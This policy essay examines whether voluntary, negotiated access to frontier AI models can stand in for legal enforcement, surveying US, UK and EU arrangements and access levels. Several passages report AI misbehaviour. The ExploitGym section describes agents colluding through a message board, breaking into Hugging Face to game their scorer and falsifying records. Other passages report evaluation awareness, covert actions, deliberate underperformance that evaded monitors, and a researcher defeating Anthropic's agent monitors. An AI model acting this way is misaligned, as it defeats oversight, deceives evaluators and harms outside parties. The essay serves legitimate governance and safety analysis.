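# Can negotiated access to evaluations replace enforcement for frontier AI developers?

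## Who examines frontier AI models, and by what right

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest existing capability. Outsiders examine these models, before or after release, for dangerous abilities, such as hacking into computer systems, or for a tendency to act in ways the developer did not intend. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they do this almost entirely through negotiated access, in which the developer agrees to let them examine a model, its evaluations or the company's facilities, and can withdraw that permission. Enforcement, by contrast, means legal power to compel information or entry, penalise a breach and stop an activity, whether or not the developer agrees.

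In a model evaluation, an evaluator, which may be a government body or an independent group, sets the model tasks and scores the results. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the task might be to find a flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little human prompting, are harder to test, because the result can look right even when the steps towards it were wrong. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent booking a flight, where a test that checks only the final booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way.

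Anyone can query a model that is already on sale. Examiners need the developer's permission for access to anything else, such as unreleased models, versions without safety training, internal test results, staff and buildings. Car safety works differently, as the Associated Press pointed out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. No federal agency has a comparable mandate for AI models.

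The American government's main evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In November 2026 the Associated Press put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. Two former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Its agreements with developers predate the new name.

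The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. METR is a non-governmental non-profit in California that measures what AI agents can do and studies how well developers monitor them.

### Three ways of being outside state control

People who describe frontier developers as "outside direct state control" may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

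The developer may be a private firm in a home state (the state whose law and officials can reach it directly) that has no binding testing law. Most of the leading developers are American, and US federal law leaves them in this position, though other laws still apply to them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists US state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, an Illinois law that requires safety audits, and California laws of October 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. State attorneys general and federal regulators are also investigating alleged harms more aggressively. But no federal law requires developers to hand over a model for examination. Congress could pass one, so the lack of control is a political choice that can be reversed.

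The developer may also be based in another state. Britain, for example, is exposed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but has little direct power over the companies. Parliament could attach conditions to sales in Britain, much as the European Union has done in its own market, and could regulate the companies' British offices. But it could not send an inspector into a data centre in Texas without American consent. The United States is in the same position with developers in China.

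METR has no public authority, and would have none even if the developer moved to a stricter country. A legislature could give such a group some authority, for instance by requiring developers to admit an outside auditor. Without that authority, the large AI companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted of independent evaluation firms.

These situations overlap in practice. When AISI tests an American model, it is dealing with a developer in another country, and it would have no statutory right to test the model even if the developer moved to London.

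### Pledges, agreements and an earlier duty to report

In July 2023, several companies pledged in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) to allow external testing before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked sixteen signatories of the White House pledges whether they would keep them, and only a handful publicly said they would (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*).

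An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump repealed it a little over a year later, on the first day of his second term. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) lists the loss of this requirement among the reasons the country is further from governing AI than it was a few years ago. The requirement covered only developers' own results and gave government testers no right to run tests themselves, so even at its strictest, the American system relied on developers' consent for direct examination.

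AISI's testing has no statutory basis. Its staff examine models that developers supply, before or after release, mainly for abilities relevant to national security and public safety. Developers can legally decline, and have at times withheld models. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that close engagement with the safety institutes in both countries would become more important, but this engagement is a company policy that OpenAI can change.

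CAISI works under written agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before and after public release. Specialists from other parts of government may take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. Developers frequently supply variants with reduced or removed safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. When safeguards are in place, a tester may see the model refuse but learn little about what it could do.

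By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had still not released. That is a lot of work for a small office, and it shows that developers hand over sensitive material without a legal order. The count is less useful as a measure of control, because it does not separate tests before release from tests after it or show how often a developer changed or delayed a model as a result. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no penalty for a developer that refuses a test or ignores a finding.

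According to the same announcement, CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. Changes in negotiated access can therefore come from the government too, after a change of president and without a vote in Congress.

### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that put security agencies in the lead. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to build classified tests of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers, both in consultation with NIST. The tests would include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides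 which models cross it. Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

The review window is narrower than most accounts suggest. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, describes a programme for sharing models before they reach the public, with access for up to 30 days before release. Under the order itself, the window closes when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only a weekend would still be within the terms. The test that triggers review covers only cyber capability, so a model with alarming knowledge of biology but modest hacking skills would not qualify.

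The order bars reading its section on frontier models as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer that refuses to take part loses its early dealings with the government but faces no legal consequence under the order. The compulsory part of the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless stresses how much institutional machinery the order creates, even if it is voluntary in form. That emphasis seems right, because a classified benchmark and a staffed review process would be useful to a later Congress that wanted to make review compulsory.

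Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details shortly before the White House briefed the industry. A company that missed the briefing had to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it had not read. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability that the government invites developers to take. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still confidential and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part. Altman had volunteered that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but the review's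 findings are not public.

The text of the White House's AI framework was still secret at the end of October. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates had asked the president to publish it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government responded on 30 October. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

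Of the 30 withheld records, 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, identifying the trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework. The system was therefore running before its rules were finished, which fits the expectation in Semafor that the framework would mirror reviews already under way.

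The list also bears on a charge by Protect Democracy. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses, without legal authority, which companies may release their products and which customers get them. The messages give some support to the claim about customers. They do not show officials blocking a release, and the June order disclaims any power to do so. However, the withheld pages include the seven that would settle what the government asks of developers and what happens if they refuse.

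### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, alongside the president. They promised four layers of control: internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording of these commitments.

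Only the company's own employees and directors, and an outside auditor it agrees to work with, may look. The government is not included. They examine whether the controls work as the company intends, while CAISI examines what the model can do, and a model with excellent controls can still have very dangerous abilities. The signatories also did not commit to publishing the auditor's findings.

The accord's deadlines date from 3 December, when officials met the companies again, with SpaceX now attending in place of xAI. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board review, as the companies "will aim" to have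 a board committee meet by that same day to review compliance.

The Accord is not enforceable, so a company that misses these dates faces no legal sanction. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. The signatories said it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. For now, a developer can evidently choose the form of scrutiny it prefers. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive attended the ceremony without signing the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed, but neither is among the five companies that have agreements with CAISI.

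Opinion on the Accord is divided. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though other questions remain open. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies much freedom while new generations of models arrive within weeks of each other.

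In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models three competing developers. Each gains commercially by arriving first and bears only part of the danger its haste creates. They get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would extend this to 69 months. Audits can lower the risk in this model by encouraging more safety work, but they do not reduce what each company gains from speed. The figures come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. The reasoning does not depend on them, because an auditor who confirms that a company's controls work has no say in how fast the company builds its next model.

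### The question, and a comparison

Every current arrangement described here needs the developer's consent to begin and usually to continue. The question is whether such access can replace enforcement when the developer is outside the direct control of whoever wants to examine its models. Access would be a substitute if it performed the functions of enforcement well enough that adding enforcement would gain little. It would be a stopgap if it were less effective than enforcement but worth having while enforcement is unavailable. The answer may differ between the US government, which could legislate, and the UK government or METR.

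Humanitarian organisations such as the International Committee of the Red Cross have long worked with armed groups they cannot command. They visit prisoners and ask for restraint with a commander's permission, which the commander can withdraw. Their experience is a natural comparison for AI evaluators who rely on negotiated access, because both must decide how much to ask for, what to keep confidential and what to do when the other side stops cooperating.

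## What access to models, evaluations and facilities can reveal

A developer that agrees to outside scrutiny must still decide what outsiders may see. Access to a model determines what an evaluator can observe as it runs, from its answers alone to the internal calculations behind them. Access to an evaluation covers the test conditions, including how many days the test lasts, which versions of the model the developer supplies and whether it shares its own results. Access to a facility covers the company's live systems, logs and staff. A developer may allow one kind of access and restrict the others, so it is hard to know what an outside body could have found just from the news that it tested a model.

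Evaluators and companies long had no common terms for these differences. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed a set of terms in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, after surveying published evaluation reports and research. They did so partly because of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how the developers that sign it should meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means in practice.

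### The model

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model prompts and read its replies, and sometimes also its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. If the model carries out a dangerous task, that is enough to prove it has a dangerous ability, and the evaluator needs no deeper access. Failing to find such an ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts and the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill at drawing abilities out. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have been unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

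Grey-box access gives an evaluator a partial view of the model's inner workings. The evaluator might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and use it to estimate how likely a harmful answer is without waiting for the model to produce one. The evaluator might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts miss, and it gives a better idea of the most a malicious user could do with the model.

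White-box access lets an evaluator read and alter a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and retrain the model towards a goal the evaluator chooses. The evaluator can then look for internal signs of deception in a model whose answers seem harmless. Charnock and colleagues expect this to give the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

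They combine model access with information and time into three levels, and regard the lowest as the minimum that the European code allows.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its chain of thought, use versions without safety training or filters | System prompt, list of safety measures, brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 working days |
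| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see word probabilities | Also a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also read and alter its internal states | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. Companies have also granted several elements of AL2 before. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters worked. But granting some elements separately doesn't show that a company will grant them all together, for every model, when a release date is pressing.

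### Time, versions and the developer's own results

Review periods range from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The European code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators often get far less. AISI and Apollo Research, a group that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Judged on time alone, that access falls below the lowest level in the table.

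According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run their existing tests and find the obvious problems. They rarely have time to design a test for the new model, adapt an old one or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. But developers keep changing a model until it ships, so an evaluator who gets more time by starting a month early may test a model rather different from the one the public gets.

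Which version the evaluator receives matters as much as the number of days. CAISI frequently receives versions with reduced safeguards, which cannot show how hard it is to get past a model's defences. Testing that requires the finished product with all its filters in place, which tends to arrive last. AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Anyone who knew only that AISI had tested the model before release would have been too reassured.

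The developer's own test results help an outsider see what the company has missed and whether it has described its findings fairly. For instance, a company might publish only scores obtained with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after someone defeated them. Developers can also disclose very little, as when OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful if true, but METR could not have checked it without seeing the results. Full transcripts would let an evaluator judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or a badly designed test.

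Generous access in one respect does not make up for tight limits in another. A thousand pages of documentation are of little use to an evaluator with five days to read them. Some flaws, such as backdoors, remain very hard to find by querying a model, however much documentation the developer provides.

### One question at increasing depth

When a model behaves well in tests, an evaluator still has to work out whether it would break its rules in real use. The model may be well behaved, or it may be able to tell a test from real use and behave better in the test. Researchers call this ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness. Developers and evaluators have published enough measurements to show how an evaluator's answer changes with access, though the figures come from different models and do not form a single series.

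An evaluator who sees only the model's replies can count violations. A low count fits both explanations.

An evaluator who can also read the chain of thought can search it for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, which found such remarks at a rate of 0.8%. Anthropic also looked inside the model, partly with probes, which are simple detectors for particular patterns in the activations, and found signs of unwritten suspicion of being tested at a rate of 6.5%. Another of its techniques, which translates activations into words, found signs of unwritten suspicion 16% of the time. These figures are estimates, since a probe can mistake some other pattern for suspicion. Even so, an evaluator with only the written reasoning would have seen the 0.8% rate and had little reason to look further.

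A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts an evaluation only if it changes the model's behaviour. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to alter the suspicion and observe the behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI did this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about a possible test, the rate of covert actions, in which the model hides what it is doing, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The unedited test had therefore shown little more than half the covert behaviour that o3 displayed without those passages. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow this experiment, because the evaluator can at best read the reasoning, not rewrite it.

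A developer's records of real use can help show how artificial a test looks to its models. In November 2026, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI compared how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in records of real work by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An outside tester with the best possible access to the models, but none to those records, could not have made this comparison.

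In all these cases the developer either did the deepest work itself or chose a partner to share it. Apollo wants to change that by giving outside evaluators at least the unedited chain of thought, the model's activations, versions with reduced safeguards and the ability to fine-tune. Anthropic has suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness in two of its models, and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo argues that when a company can suppress these patterns, its outside evaluators should be able to do so too.

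Apollo's broadest proposal is parity. If a company's own testers used a form of access, outsiders should get an equivalent unless the company can show that outsiders do not need it. Apollo earns money from such evaluations and would benefit from the rule, but most of its evidence comes from developers' own publications. Unlike a fixed list of access types, parity would not go out of date as methods improve. Its weak point is that outsiders have to take the developer's word for what its own testers used, or be on site to check.

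### Inside the company

Developers increasingly use their own agents to write code, run experiments and train or monitor other models. If one of these agents misbehaved, the damage would depend on what the company let it access and whether anyone noticed. An evaluator querying the model from outside can learn how the agent behaves but nothing about how the company monitors it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Nuclear power, banking and meat production have long had on-site inspection. A developer could instead build a replica of its systems for remote testing, but evaluators would struggle to confirm that the replica matched the original, which changes constantly. Evaluators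 on site can also compare what managers told them with what they see, and ask nearby engineers about any differences.

METR (2026) carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer, at Anthropic, and reported it in March. One METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks looking for ways to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrain its internal agents. Anthropic's staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout. METR described the access as substantial and mentioned no refusals, but the agreed scope did not cover the company's other systems. Anthropic received a 26-page report that METR has not published. METR released detailed findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

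Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. Some of the agents' activity escaped monitoring, and he could reliably fool the monitors, which are themselves AI models. Anthropic fixed one gap within a day, but he suspected that another five to 20 basic flaws remained. He thought an agent with the right knowledge could sometimes have set itself running unsupervised on the company's computers. He also thought that its position would have been fragile and that security work then under way would probably close the specific route he had found. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not every attack.

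The danger stayed low mostly because the models did not know enough to exploit the weak defences. Rein gave them 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked them to identify the good ones. The best model got 59% right, barely better than guessing, while a human specialist scored about 90% on a sample of 12. Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence in the system depended on the models' ignorance of it. Establishing both that the defences were poor and that the models were poor at attacking them required access to the monitors as well as the models. The finding could soon be out of date, because the next model may know more.

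METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its models. However, Charnock and colleagues observe that METR's published findings do not mention any check of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether the right person sees it in time to act.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, but hundreds worked together and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and data, and reached private records there. OpenAI monitored many of its agents by having other models read their chains of thought, but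 according to Charnock and colleagues, those monitors did not run on the tests involved.

OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to work on its premises before it had finished its own inquiry. METR published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators agreed with OpenAI in advance on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the design of the test had contributed.

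About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages, and around 700 of these joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents stuck with such a target started looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and much less to steal answers. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but went ahead anyway. They made part of this effort because they wrongly expected the scorer to check the records of their work for signs of cheating, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. Some also experimented with falsifying those records, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records that investigators examined.

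Hugging Face could see for itself that someone had broken in, but it could not have learned the motive, which appeared only in agents' reasoning and messages that OpenAI held. The motive matters to a developer trying to prevent a repeat, because a break-in meant to raise an agent's score calls for a different remedy from one meant to steal data.

The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The extra visits improved the result considerably. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, whether or not they showed signs of the intrusion. The investigators learned only then that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name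 of one of the leading agents. By the end they believed they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board.

The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out any experiment on why the model had behaved as it did. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and had to request data, which OpenAI supplemented on several occasions. The agreement excluded the questions that a government would most want answered: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the planned remedies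 would be effective. The Decoder reported METR's view that an investigation into root causes could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that it had flagged any important removals.

There were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from the company. The model missed data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deliberate deception in the analysis. Evaluators working on-site can still depend on the developer's product to understand what happened there.

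Both assessments were short and involved very few people. The same was true when researchers from METR and Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on a continuing basis.

### Why a passed test may mislead

Testing models before release rests on the assumption that the danger starts with release. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI had not intended for the public, so a rule requiring outside tests before every product launch would not have covered it. METR had warned in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before public deployment. AISI's leaders raised the same concern in a letter to the British prime minister in November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, they wrote that companies increasingly use their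 strongest models internally for months before releasing them and may never release some, so governments and independent researchers find out late what the models can do.

Evaluators also rely on reading a model's reasoning, which is becoming less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this a unique opportunity to spot an intention to misbehave, but cautioned that it was imperfect and might not last. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation could all deteriorate. By December 2026 AISI had measurements from pre-release tests, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the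 accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

Charnock and colleagues cite findings that OpenAI's Astra model is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. When told to, it could deliberately do badly on a test without alerting even the monitors designed to catch this. An evaluator whose agreement grants access to the full chain of thought therefore learns less from it with each new generation of models, even though the developer has not reduced access.

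Seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor better or worse at catching misbehaviour. METR found that access to the reasoning raised the average share that monitors caught from 52% to 80%, according to Charnock and colleagues. But in an AISI simulation reported by Exame, a newer version of Astra checked records in which an older version had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or an explanation. The older model's written justifications may have persuaded the newer one. AISI also noted that models from the same family may share blind spots.

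The terms of access can make this harder to determine. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. If shared blind spots are part of the problem, an evaluator needs monitors from several companies, which such a condition prohibits.

### The security objection

Developers have reason to be careful, because someone with deep access to a model could steal it, learn how to defeat its safeguards or carry trade secrets to a competitor. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, sets out seven categories of risk, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They include theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login credentials and access that persists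 after it should have ended. The report rates each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to entry into the developer's computing infrastructure. Google supported the project, and some participants came from AI companies, which have an interest in how large these risks appear. But evaluators are attractive targets, and METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

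Hurel and colleagues recommend safeguards familiar from other kinds of security work. Evaluators should have only the permissions and information their task requires, for a limited time, and both sides should plan as if an intruder will get in somewhere. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of a meeting in May 2026, adds controlled testing environments, monitoring of the evaluators and a division of duties so that no single person holds too much access. Participants in that meeting took the security risks seriously but still thought that testing mainly through an external interface was no longer adequate for the most advanced models and that evaluators needed deeper access.

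Deeper access can sometimes be safer. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, which a thief could use from anywhere. An evaluator in the developer's offices can work on a company computer in a supervised room and leave without taking any files. But evaluators on site can also overhear conversations about unrelated work. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping them physically apart from that work and making them wait before joining a competitor. American law similarly makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

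These measures take staff time, and a developer in the middle of a release may have little to spare. They address most of the reasons for refusing access outright. They help less when a developer refuses a particular request on security grounds, because an outsider who has not seen the system can hardly judge whether the risk is real. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer grant any additional request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator. Under a voluntary agreement, the evaluator can dispute that explanation but cannot force the developer to grant the request.

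## What enforcement does, and what would count as a substitute

An evaluator who relies on negotiation cannot compel a developer to grant access. Enforcement provides that power, and it also lets regulators fine companies, take products off the market and order companies to repair damage. Companies that know this behave differently even when no inspector is present. Negotiated access might serve one of these functions well and another not at all, so whether it can replace enforcement may depend on the function.

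### Five functions

Enforcement can compel information by giving regulators the power to demand it or by giving companies a standing duty to report it. The power to demand information is of little use when nobody outside the company suspects a problem, which is why airlines and drug makers have to report certain incidents without being asked.

Enforcement also deters breaches. How well it deters them depends on the size of the penalty, the chance that someone notices the breach, and whether the company believes officials will impose the penalty. Even a huge maximum fine deters very little if nobody expects to pay it.

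Some harms are too large or too permanent for a later fine to repair, so regulators in dangerous industries can usually stop an activity. For AI, that could mean holding back a release, halting a training run or shutting down a model the developer uses internally, even if the developer thinks it is safe. An evaluator without this power has to persuade the developer to stop.

After something has gone wrong, enforcement can make the developer fix the flaw, tell the people affected and pay for the damage. Much of this happens through ordinary courts and needs no specialist AI regulator.

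Finally, a law can bind rivals equally. A developer that spends two extra months on testing may lose customers to one that does not, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. Developers seem to feel the need for such a rule. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Any of them could have slowed down alone, but the incentives Gan modelled discourage it.

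### Tests for a substitute

A substitute would have to perform all five functions about as well as enforcement does in practice, given its delays and gaps. Comparing it with a regulator that sees everything and acts at once would be unfair, because no voluntary scheme could match that.

| Function | Access passes if | Access fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling information | The developer hands over damaging facts while others can still act on them, and outsiders can check for gaps | Evaluators or victims learn of serious incidents months late, or from the press |
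| Deterring breaches | A developer that breaks an agreement loses something it values, and could see that coming | Developers miss deadlines or ignore findings at no cost |
| Stopping a dangerous activity | A developer that wanted to go ahead holds back because an evaluator objected | Developers halt only when they already wanted to |
| Securing repair | The developer fixes the flaw, an outsider confirms it, and injured parties get notice and compensation | The developer alone decides that the problem is solved |
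| Binding rivals equally | All leading developers accept the same terms and none gains by leaving | A developer can opt out, or choose easier terms, and win business from those that stay |

One good example shows that access can perform a function, but not that it does so reliably. Anthropic took one day to fix a gap that METR found, which partly passes the repair test, but the repair was easy and the company had every reason to want it. A repair that demanded more of the company would be better evidence.

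Access that passes only some of the tests can still be a stopgap, or a complement to enforcement, where each works better with the other in place. The same arrangement may be a stopgap in the United States, which has no federal testing law, and a complement in the European Union, which has one.

### What the European Union can compel

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Such models can do many kinds of task and include those behind chatbots and agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks the enforcement powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The powers form a sequence in which each step puts more pressure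 on the company.

Enforcement starts with *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, which lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are not enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm), particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The article mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, letting the Commission require access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)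 and to the infrastructure that hosts it, and inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging, so that the company cannot see what the examiners are testing.

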